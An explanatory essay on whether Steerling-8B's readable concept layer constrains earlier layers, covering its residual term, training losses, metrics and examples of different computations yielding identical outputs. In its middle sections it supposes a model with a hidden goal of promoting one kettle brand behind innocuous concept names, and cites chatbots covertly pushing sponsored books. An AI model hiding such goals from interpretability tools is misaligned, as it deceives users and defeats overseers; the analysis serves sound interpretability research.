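# Whether a readable final layer constrains the reasoning in a language model's earlier layers

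## What would it mean for a readable final layer to constrain earlier reasoning?

A readable final layer is a component of some language models that rewrites the model's internal state, just before the model produces each word, as a weighted sum of concepts with names a person can read. Along with each word, the model gives a list of how much each concept contributed to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, trained at the company Guide Labs. The list is appealing because people can see what a neural network produces, but usually not why. However, a language model does most of its computation in earlier layers, and the named concepts appear only at the end. Whether the list constrains that earlier computation depends on what "constrain" means, and it can mean at least three different things.

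### From a prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for teaching non-experts what happens inside a language model, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The model then keeps one list for each token position and revises it layer by layer. The list at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state, and it might contain 4,096 numbers.

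Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, makes two revisions. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the state at "of" can come to reflect that the sentence is about the Colosseum. A second component, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms the state at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result as a sum. If a_k and m_k stand for what attention and the perceptron add in layer k, the hidden state after the last of L layers is

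h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the embedding. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The sum is less transparent than it looks. Each term depends, through non-linear functions, on the terms before it, so to find out what layer 20 adds one has to run the nineteen layers below it.

These middle states affect the model's answer. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a user copies the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt. Replacing that one state changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The backbone is all the layers together, and "upstream computation" is everything the backbone does before the final layer.

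The last hidden state then goes to the output head, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its vector with the last hidden state, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries (*Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan", with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 1%. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

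Every ordinary language model already ends in a linear step. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, observe that architectures with very different hidden layers all share "a single linear mapping, followed by a softmax". In any of them, anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each entry of the final hidden state contributes to a logit. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the logit for "Rome" is a sum of 4,096 products, which can be sorted by size. Sorting them would reveal little, because the entries aren't labeled with what they represent, and single units in a network often respond to several things that people would consider unrelated.

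A standard language model already computes its output from a sum, and a concept layer changes the terms of that sum to named concepts. In the version Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the layer takes the last hidden state, estimates how strongly each concept is present, and replaces the hidden state with a sum of concept vectors weighted by those estimates, which then goes to the output head. Before the concept layer, they write, the transformer "still maps tokens to hidden states as usual".

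### Birds, concepts and probes

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. Examples include "a dog", "words of praise", and patterns that a network uses consistently but people have no word for. A concept activation is a number that measures how strongly a concept is present at a position.

Researchers can look for concepts in an ordinary model by training a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property from them, such as whether a sentence is about food. The probe takes no part in the model's own predictions. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

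A concept bottleneck model predicts an answer from scores for a fixed set of concepts that people choose. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the name, but the idea is older. A function g maps the input x to the concept scores, and a function f maps those scores to the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the concept scores.

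Their standard example is bird identification, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes covering such things as wing colour and beak shape. The network turns a photograph into 112 scores, and a single linear layer turns the scores into a species. A person who sees that the wing is red, not black, can overwrite the wing-colour scores, and the species prediction changes to match. The bottleneck versions were somewhat less accurate, misclassifying between 19.9% and 24.3% of test photographs, depending on how Koh and colleagues trained them, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. But their concept scores were much more reliable than any the researchers could recover from a standard network after training, with about 3% wrong, against 9% for linear probes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) later applied the design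 to language models, for both classifying and generating text.

The bird model's backbone could identify the species first and derive the attributes from it. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network could therefore score well on all 112 attributes by recognising the species from its general look and filling in that species' standard attributes. The final layer would then predict the species from attributes that the backbone had itself inferred from the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which examines models trained on the same photographs, describes this possibility for a "curved beak" score. The formula f(g(x)) allows it because the formula doesn't specify how g computes the attributes.

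### Three claims in one word

"The concept layer constrains the model" could mean that the layer makes the backbone unable to carry out certain calculations. Transformers do have limits of this kind. Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and no prompt or amount of training changes that. A concept layer would limit computation in the same way if it made some reasoning impossible for the backbone, such as reasoning about matters missing from the concept list. Barez and colleagues distinguish concept bottlenecks, which impose a semantic constraint by making predictions pass through a set of human concepts, from designs that impose structural constraints, such as forcing most of a network's connections to zero.

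A more modest claim is that the readable layer constrains only the output. The backbone may compute anything, but only what the concept activations carry can affect the next token. The bird model has this property by construction. It would lose the property if its designers added a direct connection from the photograph to the species, a "side channel", because that connection might carry information about the concept someone was trying to edit.

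The effect of a limit on the output depends on how much information can still pass through it, as the ordinary output head shows. In Godey and Artzi's experiments, the head maps at most 4,096 numbers to logits for 49,152 tokens, so it cannot produce every possible pattern of probabilities. But they also prove that a hidden state of just two numbers is enough, in principle, to rank the right token first and give it a probability very close to the right one, however large the vocabulary. The limit therefore rules out almost nothing about which single token the model can predict next.

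The remaining claim is that the final layer affects what earlier layers learn during training. A network learns from gradients, which are corrections that start from the error at the output and pass backwards through the layers, so the final layer influences the corrections that every earlier layer receives. Godey and Artzi measured this effect for ordinary output heads. They trained eight models with the same two-billion-parameter design and varied only the effective width of the head, from 32 to 4,096. The model with the widest head needed only 700 million tokens of text to reach the level that the narrowest reached after about 11 billion. They also found that 95–99% of the gradient's magnitude is lost at the head in several families of existing models. A final layer can therefore change what earlier layers learn without limiting what they are able to compute.

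Those experiments concern efficiency, whereas a concept layer is supposed to push a model towards reasoning in the named terms. The bird work provides some evidence of such a push. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training (forest paths for one, say) and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network, which had learned to use the scenery, misidentified 63% of the birds. The bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%, a clear improvement but still a high error rate. The researchers caution that the benefit depends on which concepts the designers choose.

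Some of the three claims can be true of a system while others are false, so demonstrating one does not establish the others. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers whose developers freeze a finished network and train only a concept layer and a classifier on top. The frozen backbone computes what it computed before, so the concept layer neither limits its computation nor puts training pressure on it. Any constraint has to be on the output. Even there, good performance is weak evidence that the concept names mean anything, because random projections with no semantic content also reached competitive accuracy.

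### A recommendation with an undisclosed goal

For example, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to merit. When a chatbot was told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with 22.4% when a search page only ranked those books near the top. When the chatbot was also told to hide its purpose, 40.7% still picked one, and participants identified the promoted books with 9.5% accuracy, counting those who noticed nothing as zero.

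Those chatbots were following instructions from the experimenters. Suppose instead that training has left a model with the goal of increasing sales of one brand of kettle, and that nobody has told the user or the developer. When the user asks which kettle to buy, the model names that brand, and the concept list for the answer is "helpful advice, price, quality". A second model without that goal might recommend the same kettle on its merits and show the same list. Barez and colleagues point out that identical behaviour can come from radically different computations. What would each claim about the concept layer rule out?

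If the readable layer limited computation in the way a worried user would want, the first model could not exist. Its backbone could not represent the sales goal, or compare kettles by how well they served that goal, unless a matching concept appeared on the list. A list without "advertising" would then be good evidence that no such reasoning had taken place, an inference that no other reading of "constrain" supports.

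A limit on the output would still allow the model to pursue a goal, but would restrict how that goal could affect the answer. The model could compute in its middle layers which kettle served its purpose, but to put the brand name into the answer it would have to change the concept activations, perhaps by raising "quality". The goal could influence that word only through the listed concepts, so its influence would appear as a score under a respectable name. A reader would then have to know whether a high score for "quality" reflects the kettle or something else that raises the score, which is the "curved beak" problem again. By itself, this kind of limit also applies to one token at a time, while a recommendation spans many.

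Training pressure would not rule anything out with certainty, but it could make the hidden goal less likely to form, or more likely to appear on the list once it had formed. The size of either effect would depend on what the training labels rewarded. In the scheme that Ismail and colleagues describe, the labels record which concepts occur somewhere in a stretch of text. Openly promotional copy would presumably carry a label such as "advertising", and a model would learn to activate that concept when writing it. But an annotator who saw only the text of a biased recommendation written as neutral advice would label it "helpful advice, price, quality", and training on that label would teach the model to produce exactly the list that the user sees.

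## How does a language model with a readable final layer work?

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has a 32-layer transformer as its backbone and a concept layer between the backbone and the output head. It is a diffusion language model, so unlike the models described so far, it does not write strictly from left to right. In training, it learns to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a mask marker. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and fills in the positions it is most confident about first. Each position can draw on the others in its block and on all earlier blocks. The concept layer does not depend on this design, and Ismail and colleagues also fitted the same kind of layer to left-to-right models.

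### From a hidden state to a list of concepts

The last hidden state, h, is a list of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks, or heads, read it. The known head f estimates how strongly each labelled concept is present, and the unknown head g does the same for concepts that have no labels:

k = σ(f(h)) and u = σ(g(h)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The list k holds the activations of 33,732 known concepts, and u holds those of 101,196 unknown concepts. The activations don't have to sum to 1, so many can be close to 1 at once.

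Each concept also has a vector of 4,096 numbers, which training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The layer multiplies every vector by its activation and adds up the results, separately for the known vectors K and the unknown vectors U:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … and û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

After the last stage of its pretraining, Steerling-8B uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so a reader has at most 160 terms to look at.

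These two sums rarely add up to h exactly. The residual term is the difference, ε = h − k̂ − û, and the output head receives all three parts together:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

If W_y is the output head's vector for token y, the logit for that token is

h̄·W_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The first two terms break down further into one number per concept. This split is exact because the output head is linear. In *modeling steerling*, a file in the released code, the backbone's final rescaling step comes before the output head, and the head adds no constant, so no non-linear step follows the sum.

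### One logit, worked through

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2.5, 1.0), and the model had three concepts. Two are known: "ancient monuments", with vector (2, 0) and activation 0.9, and "travel", with vector (1, 1) and activation 0.2. The third is unknown, with vector (0, 2) and activation 0.5. Then k̂ = (2.0, 0.2), û = (0, 1.0), and the residual term is the rest of h, (0.5, −0.2). If the output head's vector is (2, 1) for "Rome" and (1, −2) for "Milan", the logits split as follows.

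| Part of the sum | "Rome" | "Milan" |
|---|---|---|
| "ancient monuments" (known) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| "travel" (known) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| unknown concept | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| residual term | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| logit | 6.0 | 0.5 |

A reader can see from the table that "ancient monuments" supplies 3.6 of the 6.0 points for "Rome", and that setting this concept to zero should lower the logit to 2.4. The edit does this without rerunning the backbone. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tries to correct Steerling-8B's errors in this way, using a function that replaces the predicted activations with chosen values.

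The edit works only if ε keeps its original value. If the layer recalculated ε after the edit, the residual term would grow by the amount the edit removed, and the logit for "Rome" would return to 6.0.

### Why the sum always comes to h

The same cancellation happens whenever the model runs without edits. Putting the definition of ε into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

Madsen and colleagues note this identity in an appendix. It means that, in normal use, the output head receives the same hidden state it would receive without the concept layer, so deleting the layer would leave every logit unchanged. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones would change the known and unknown parts, but ε would change by the opposite amount, and the new table would still add up to 6.0. The exactness of the split is therefore not evidence about whether the concepts mean anything.

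So the layer describes the hidden state without restricting what the backbone computes or what reaches the output. It could constrain the model only through training, where ε is sometimes missing.

The design that Ismail and colleagues published in December 2025 had no residual term, so the head received only h̄ = k̂ + û. In the toy example, "Rome" would get 5.2 and "Milan" −0.4. Anything the two heads failed to reconstruct was lost, so that layer did limit the output. But the limit was looser than it sounds, because training pushed the unknown part towards h − k̂_GT, where k̂_GT is the sum of the vectors for the concepts labelled as present. The unknown concepts therefore had to supply everything the labels left out. If both heads had met their targets perfectly, h̄ would again have equalled h.

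Madsen and colleagues tested leaving out the residual term, ε, in smaller models of roughly one billion parameters. Without it, the models' error at predicting text was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with ε (guessing gives 25%). The team judged this loss of performance too large and kept the term.

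That is hard to reconcile with the December results, in which models with and without a concept layer had nearly overlapping learning curves. A change to the unknown concepts may explain the difference. To save memory, the later design builds all 101,196 unknown vectors from 256 shared ones, so û can vary along only 256 independent directions out of 4,096. Without the residual term ε, the known concepts would have to cover the other 3,840. Madsen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, always starting from the compressed version, so their tests don't show how an uncompressed layer would perform without ε.

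Guide Labs also describes the residual term, ε, as a "small correction term" in the documentation for its software package. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing ε from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This does not contradict the ablation (a test that removes one component to see what it contributed), because removing ε after training is different from training a model without it. But a small average effect on a few benchmarks doesn't show how much ε matters for particular tokens.

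### What training adds

Madsen and colleagues train the model on four losses, quantities that training tries to make small.

The language-modelling loss measures how badly the model predicts the hidden tokens. It applies to h̄, after the concept layer.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk of text, typically about 150 tokens for web pages, so the loss combines the model's activations at individual tokens. If k_t is a concept's activation at token t, the estimated probability that the concept appears in the chunk is 1 minus the product of (1 − k_t) over all its tokens. For three tokens with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. A high activation at any one token is enough to match the label, so the model has to learn which token that should be without being given its position.

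The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and its target, h − k̂_GT. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones express. It detects only linear relationships, so the two parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square can.

In the main training run, the last two losses adjust only the unknown head, and only the language-modelling loss and the concept loss train the backbone. The concept loss requires only that the hidden state contain enough information for a small head to recover the labels. The hidden state may also contain anything else, and the backbone may compute the labelled information in any way. This resembles training a probe and the model together, then adding the probe's result to the sum.

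Residual dropout is one of two further techniques that stop the three parts from always adding up to h during training. It randomly zeroes values of ε, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in a later stage called mid-training. Because the output head receives only part of the residual term, training then favors putting useful information into the concepts.

The other is teacher forcing, in which the training program discards the model's own k̂ at some steps and gives the output head k̂_GT instead. This is meant to prevent information leakage. Without it, the language-modelling loss would push the known activations to carry information that helps prediction but that their labels don't describe. The program uses teacher forcing at every step at first, reduces it to half the steps during the main run, and stops using it in mid-training, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in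 use.

Madsen and colleagues tested this schedule in an ablation that let teacher forcing fall to zero during the main run instead of keeping it at half. The small models performed just as well on benchmarks, but a score for how well the concept vectors matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed at half. Good predictions therefore did not require the named slots to represent the concepts they were named for. The amount of leakage that remains in a finished model has to be measured separately.

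Teacher forcing for the unknown part replaces û with h − k̂_GT. When the known part is teacher-forced too, the two parts add up to h whatever the labels are. Both substitutions apply at the start of training, so the output head first learns from an unrestricted hidden state.

People disagree about whether to train on concept labels at all. A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release warns that this training could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

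### What the 0.876 counts

The most prominent measure of whether Steerling-8B really uses its concepts is "concept contribution". For one token it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

and Madsen and colleagues average it over predictions on text that the model has not seen. It rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during the main run and stands at 0.876 after mid-training. It is tempting to read this as "named concepts explain 88% of each prediction", but the formula does not support that reading.

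The formula adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. In the table above, the known concepts add 1.6 to the logit for "Milan" and the unknown concept subtracts 2.0. Together the concepts lower the logit by 0.4, and it is positive only because of the residual term. Concept contribution for "Milan" is still 3.6 out of 4.5, or 0.80.

The 0.876 figure also pools known and unknown concepts. For "Rome" the pooled score is 0.87, of which known concepts make up 0.70. For "Milan" the known share is only 0.36. None of the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues define separates known from unknown concepts, and the announcement's figure of "over 84%" also covers the whole concept layer. Judging by 0.876 alone, the known share could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything.

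In the ablations, removing ε brings concept contribution to exactly 1.0 because no other term remains in the formula, and Madsen and colleagues say this is no sign of a better decomposition. Giving the unknown concepts their full set of vectors, instead of 256 shared ones, raised the score from about 0.80 to about 0.90 in the small models. This added capacity only to the unknown concepts, which are unlabelled, and the scores for how well known concepts matched their names stayed the same. At least some of the measured contribution therefore depends on the capacity of the unknown concepts. Using five unknown concepts for every known one, instead of three, made no measurable difference.

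In one published example, a user asks Steerling-8B whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model responds with advice to spread the risk. The leading concepts for one passage of the answer are "Risk and Danger" at 0.017, "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011 and "Retail Speculative Trading" at 0.0094, followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The names fit, but if the numbers are shares of the total, the top five make up only about 5% of it, and if they are measured in logits, as the accompanying formula suggests, they are tiny. Either way, a short list of sensible names can leave out most of the total.

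Some of the unknown concepts may be readable too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies what an unknown concept represents by finding the tokens whose logits its vector raises most. This can produce convincing names, but people assign them after training, which used no label to fix that concept's meaning.

### How well the names fit

The known concepts can be checked with the same method. An AI judge sees a concept's name, its description and the tokens that its vector promotes, and rates the match from 1 to 5. Steerling-8B averages 3.77 over a random sample of concepts. No loss in the main run trains this match directly, so the score is some evidence that the vectors have taken on the intended meanings. However, it measures only a concept's effect on the output, not what activates the concept. In the kettle example, a "quality" concept could promote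 words like "durable" and "well-made", and score a 5, even though its activation rose because the backbone was favouring a brand. For activations, the announcement reports 96.2% AUC for detecting known concepts in unseen text, meaning that a passage with a concept's label gets a higher score than one without it about 96% of the time. This test relies on the labels, so it can't reveal anything they omit.

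The labels come from Atlas, an automated pipeline. A language model attached about 500 million free-form tags to 44 million chunks of text, and a clustering program grouped the tags. More than 33,000 groups remained after filtering and merging, each named by a language model. Almost all of the labels describe subject matter, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and eight relate to alignment.

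Madsen and colleagues had people check the concepts, because a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster. Nine people looked at the words that were unusually common in the passages for each of 100 concepts, without seeing the concepts' names. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, borderline in 27%, and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, above names written by other participants (3.50) and well above names borrowed from similar concepts (2.72 and 2.08).

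That is good evidence that most of the vocabulary makes sense to people, although the study covered 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library. The study compared names with passages of training text and did not involve Steerling-8B, so it does not show that the model's activation for "Risk and Danger" tracks risk and danger.

The concept layer takes up about 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% in the largest models. They also find that all four interpretability metrics improve as training compute grows. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes this to larger models keeping concepts more distinct and to more training data bringing the concepts closer to human meanings. For Steerling-8B, the trend from small models predicted a concept contribution of 0.919 and a name match of 3.87, both somewhat higher than the measured values.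 Steerling-8B scores 46.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3 8B. All four metrics describe the concept layer, so they could improve as models grow even if the earlier layers became harder to understand.

### The guarantee, as its designers state it

Madsen and colleagues are precise about what they claim. They call a model "inherently interpretable" with respect to a particular kind of attribution, meaning an account of how much each of several things contributed to an output, if training produces a model that meets five conditions:

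- Nativeness: the things that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the edits are of a kind that the model met in training.
- Interpretation: each human description accurately describes what its variable encodes.
- Coverage: the credited variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the remainder is reported.

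Agreement follows from the linear output head, as long as ε stays fixed during the edit. Nativeness is less clear, because the program calculates the concept terms on the way to the output, but since h̄ = h, the unedited output would be the same without that calculation. A defender could reply that edits change the output as predicted, and that dropout has trained the output head to work with part of ε missing. This reply is fair, but it relies on how the model was trained rather than on the equation.

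There is a tradeoff between interpretation and coverage. Coverage of 0.876 depends on counting the unknown concepts, which have no description fixed in advance. Without them, coverage would be the known concepts' share, which the metric does not give. Madsen and colleagues also point out that the first three conditions can hold while interpretation fails. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of editing that variable, but the label would still be incomplete.

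Validity was hard to achieve in practice. To steer the model towards a concept, the team adds that concept's vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer of the backbone onwards. They tested this with 72 random concepts on a late checkpoint from the main run. For about a third of the concepts, activation stayed near zero however strongly they steered. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency, scoring 1.156 against 1.020 for steering on a scale that goes up to 2. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been trained with such additions. After they added short phases of training with them to mid-training, the steering score rose to 1.148. So a vector with a definite role at the concept layer did not automatically have the same role in earlier layers, and the backbone had to learn that role separately.

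None of the five conditions covers how the backbone computes h. Madsen and colleagues offer a second kind of attribution that traces back through the backbone, measuring how a logit responds as each word of the prompt changes gradually from the mask marker to the actual word. This shows which words mattered, but not what the model did with them. They write that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency" and that their guarantee is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". The kettle model from the previous section, with its undisclosed sales goal, could meet all five conditions for concept attribution as long as the concepts on its list were accurately named and accounted for enough of the sum.

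### An unlabelled layer beside the concepts

The Concept Bottleneck Large Language Model of Sun and colleagues is an earlier attempt at the same problem, with far fewer concepts. When it was applied to news articles, for example, its concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Individual units in the network each represent one concept and contribute linearly to the final scores, so a user can read and edit them much as in Steerling-8B.

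A handful of news categories cannot determine the next word, so for generating text the model also has an unsupervised layer beside the concept units, and the output depends on both. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, classes the model among those with a side channel. In Steerling-8B, the unknown concepts and the residual term together serve the same function as this unsupervised layer.

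The two designs keep the labelled and unlabelled parts separate in different ways. Steerling-8B penalises linear correlation between them. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training, in which one component is trained to detect the concepts from the unlabelled layer while that layer is trained to prevent the detection. In principle, this can remove overlap that a correlation penalty misses, but only if the detecting component can find it.

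Both training methods discourage overlap between the unlabelled layer and the labelled concepts. This protects the user's ability to edit, because switching off the sport unit would have little effect if the unlabelled layer also contained "sport". Neither method limits what else that layer may hold. For example, a sales goal with no matching concept would not count as overlap, so neither method would discourage the model from representing it there.

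A strict bottleneck, with no unlabelled part, would close that path to the output, but it limits only what reaches the output, as the bird classifiers showed. The survey's claim that such a design "guarantees that the reasoning process is grounded in the defined concepts" is therefore too strong. For language models, a strict bottleneck also has the practical drawback of discarding whatever the chosen concepts fail to capture. The residual ablation suggests that this drawback can be serious even with unknown concepts to help, and Guide Labs chose to keep the residual term.

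## Does a readable final layer limit what earlier layers can compute?

With its residual term, Steerling-8B's concept layer passes the last hidden state on unchanged, so it cannot limit the backbone while the model is in use. A stricter concept layer would still calculate its activations from the last hidden state. Many different computations can end in the same hidden state, and therefore in the same activations, so a person reading the activations cannot tell which computation took place.

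The claim about the concept layer follows from the layer's formulas, which take only the last hidden state as input. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* usually reports concepts for a whole chunk of text, by adding up each concept's contributions over the chunk's tokens. That total depends on several hidden states and the tokens the model chose, but not on how the backbone arrived at them. The claim that different computations can produce the same hidden state needs examples.

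### Two ways to add 47 and 38

Suppose two backbones both add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. They use the same set of fixed vectors, one for each possible sum, and write the vector for the correct sum into the last hidden state. One backbone looks up each pair in a stored table of 10,000 answers. The other works digit by digit, as people do on paper. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8.

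If the vector for 85 is (2, 1), and both models have the same concept layer, they compare as follows.

| | Lookup table | Digit-by-digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | the entry for (47, 38) | 15, a carried 1, and 8 |
| Last hidden state | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| "addition", with vector (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "numbers in the eighties", with vector (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual term | (1.1, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.2) |
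| Answer | 85 | 85 |

The columns would match for all 10,000 pairs, so no test on those pairs could tell the two models apart from the concept layer. Editing the concepts wouldn't distinguish them either, because removing "addition" would change each logit by the same amount in both models.

The two models would still behave differently if they were damaged or given larger numbers. Damage to one table entry spoils one answer. If the digit-by-digit model stops carrying from the units column, 47 + 38 comes out as 75, and 4,500 of the 10,000 sums are wrong, because 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits add up to 10 or more. The table has no entry for 147 + 38, while the digit-by-digit method needs only one more column. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with larger numbers would want to know which method it uses, which the concept list doesn't show.

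Training can produce both kinds of solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised the addition table, then learned to calculate the answers by a general procedure. Its hidden states may well have changed too, so this example fits less closely than the invented pair.

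### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks whose outputs are effectively identical. The first, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each Picbreeder picture is drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its hue, saturation and brightness. For the second network, the researchers used the same architecture but started from random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The picture covers the whole range of inputs, so networks that draw the same picture behave the same everywhere on the grid.

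The networks look very different inside. The original represents the skull's left-right symmetry early and keeps it through the later layers, with separate units for features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output, after twelve layers of what the researchers call a disorganised patchwork. Changing one particular weight in the original smoothly opens the mouth, while changing any weight in the copy produces a meaningless distortion. The researchers also looked along other directions in case the copy had the same orderly features in a rotated form, but did not find them.

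This is good evidence that very different computations can give the same output, but the output is only three readable numbers per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness). A concept layer that reads 4,096 numbers could reveal differences that don't show up in three. The adding machines show that even a perfect reading of the last hidden state can fail to reveal such differences, but they are hypothetical.

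The hidden differences can matter later. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained both kinds of network on one part of the picture, such as the mouth, moving it towards a new shape and back thirty times. The Picbreeder skull kept the rest of its face. The conventionally trained versions gradually lost theirs, even though the researchers had searched for the settings that made them forget least. (When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot badly.)

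In another test, Lehman and Stanley added spare units to the Picbreeder networks, with outgoing connections so weak that the pictures stayed the same. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot during later training. Someone who saw only the pictures would have had no warning of this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

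### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example of networks solving one problem in different ways, though the example is less clear-cut than it first appeared. The researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 59. The networks place the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" procedure, a network adds the angles of the two numbers, much as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. In the "pizza" procedure, it finds which slice of the circle contains the midpoint between the two numbers. Networks with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock procedure, while those with fixed attention appeared to use the pizza procedure.

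These two procedures do not give identical final states. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor comes from the midpoint, which lies near the centre of the circle when a and b are almost opposite each other, so its direction is hard to determine. Both formulas favour the right answer, but the pizza network's score for it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to tell the networks apart. So different procedures can leave traces at the output, which is consistent with the many-to-one argument because that argument is only that they don't have to.

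Finding such traces depends on knowing what to look for. In a check in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock formulas account for 81% of the variation in artificial pizza data, and the pizza formulas account for the same share in artificial clock data. Someone who had thought of only one procedure could get a fairly good fit and settle on the wrong explanation.

Later work disputes that the two procedures are distinct. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information from several cycles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had released,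 along with hundreds of their own, and found the flat, pizza-like disc in the first layer of both kinds. In their account, the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a third design, which places the two numbers' vectors side by side, starts with a doughnut-shaped surface that takes four numbers to describe, while the disc takes two. All the designs end with logits arranged roughly in a circle. The researchers count the designs' solutions as a single family, because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. The number of algorithms therefore depends on how finely one describes them. The many-to-one argument requires only that different intermediate states lead to similar outputs, as they do in these networks.

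A readable final layer can also give different names to the same calculation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-ten addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. A concept layer on that model might show "calendar" for one question and "time of day" for another, depending on the subject, and a reader could easily miss that the model did the same calculation for both.

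### Less information does not mean less computation

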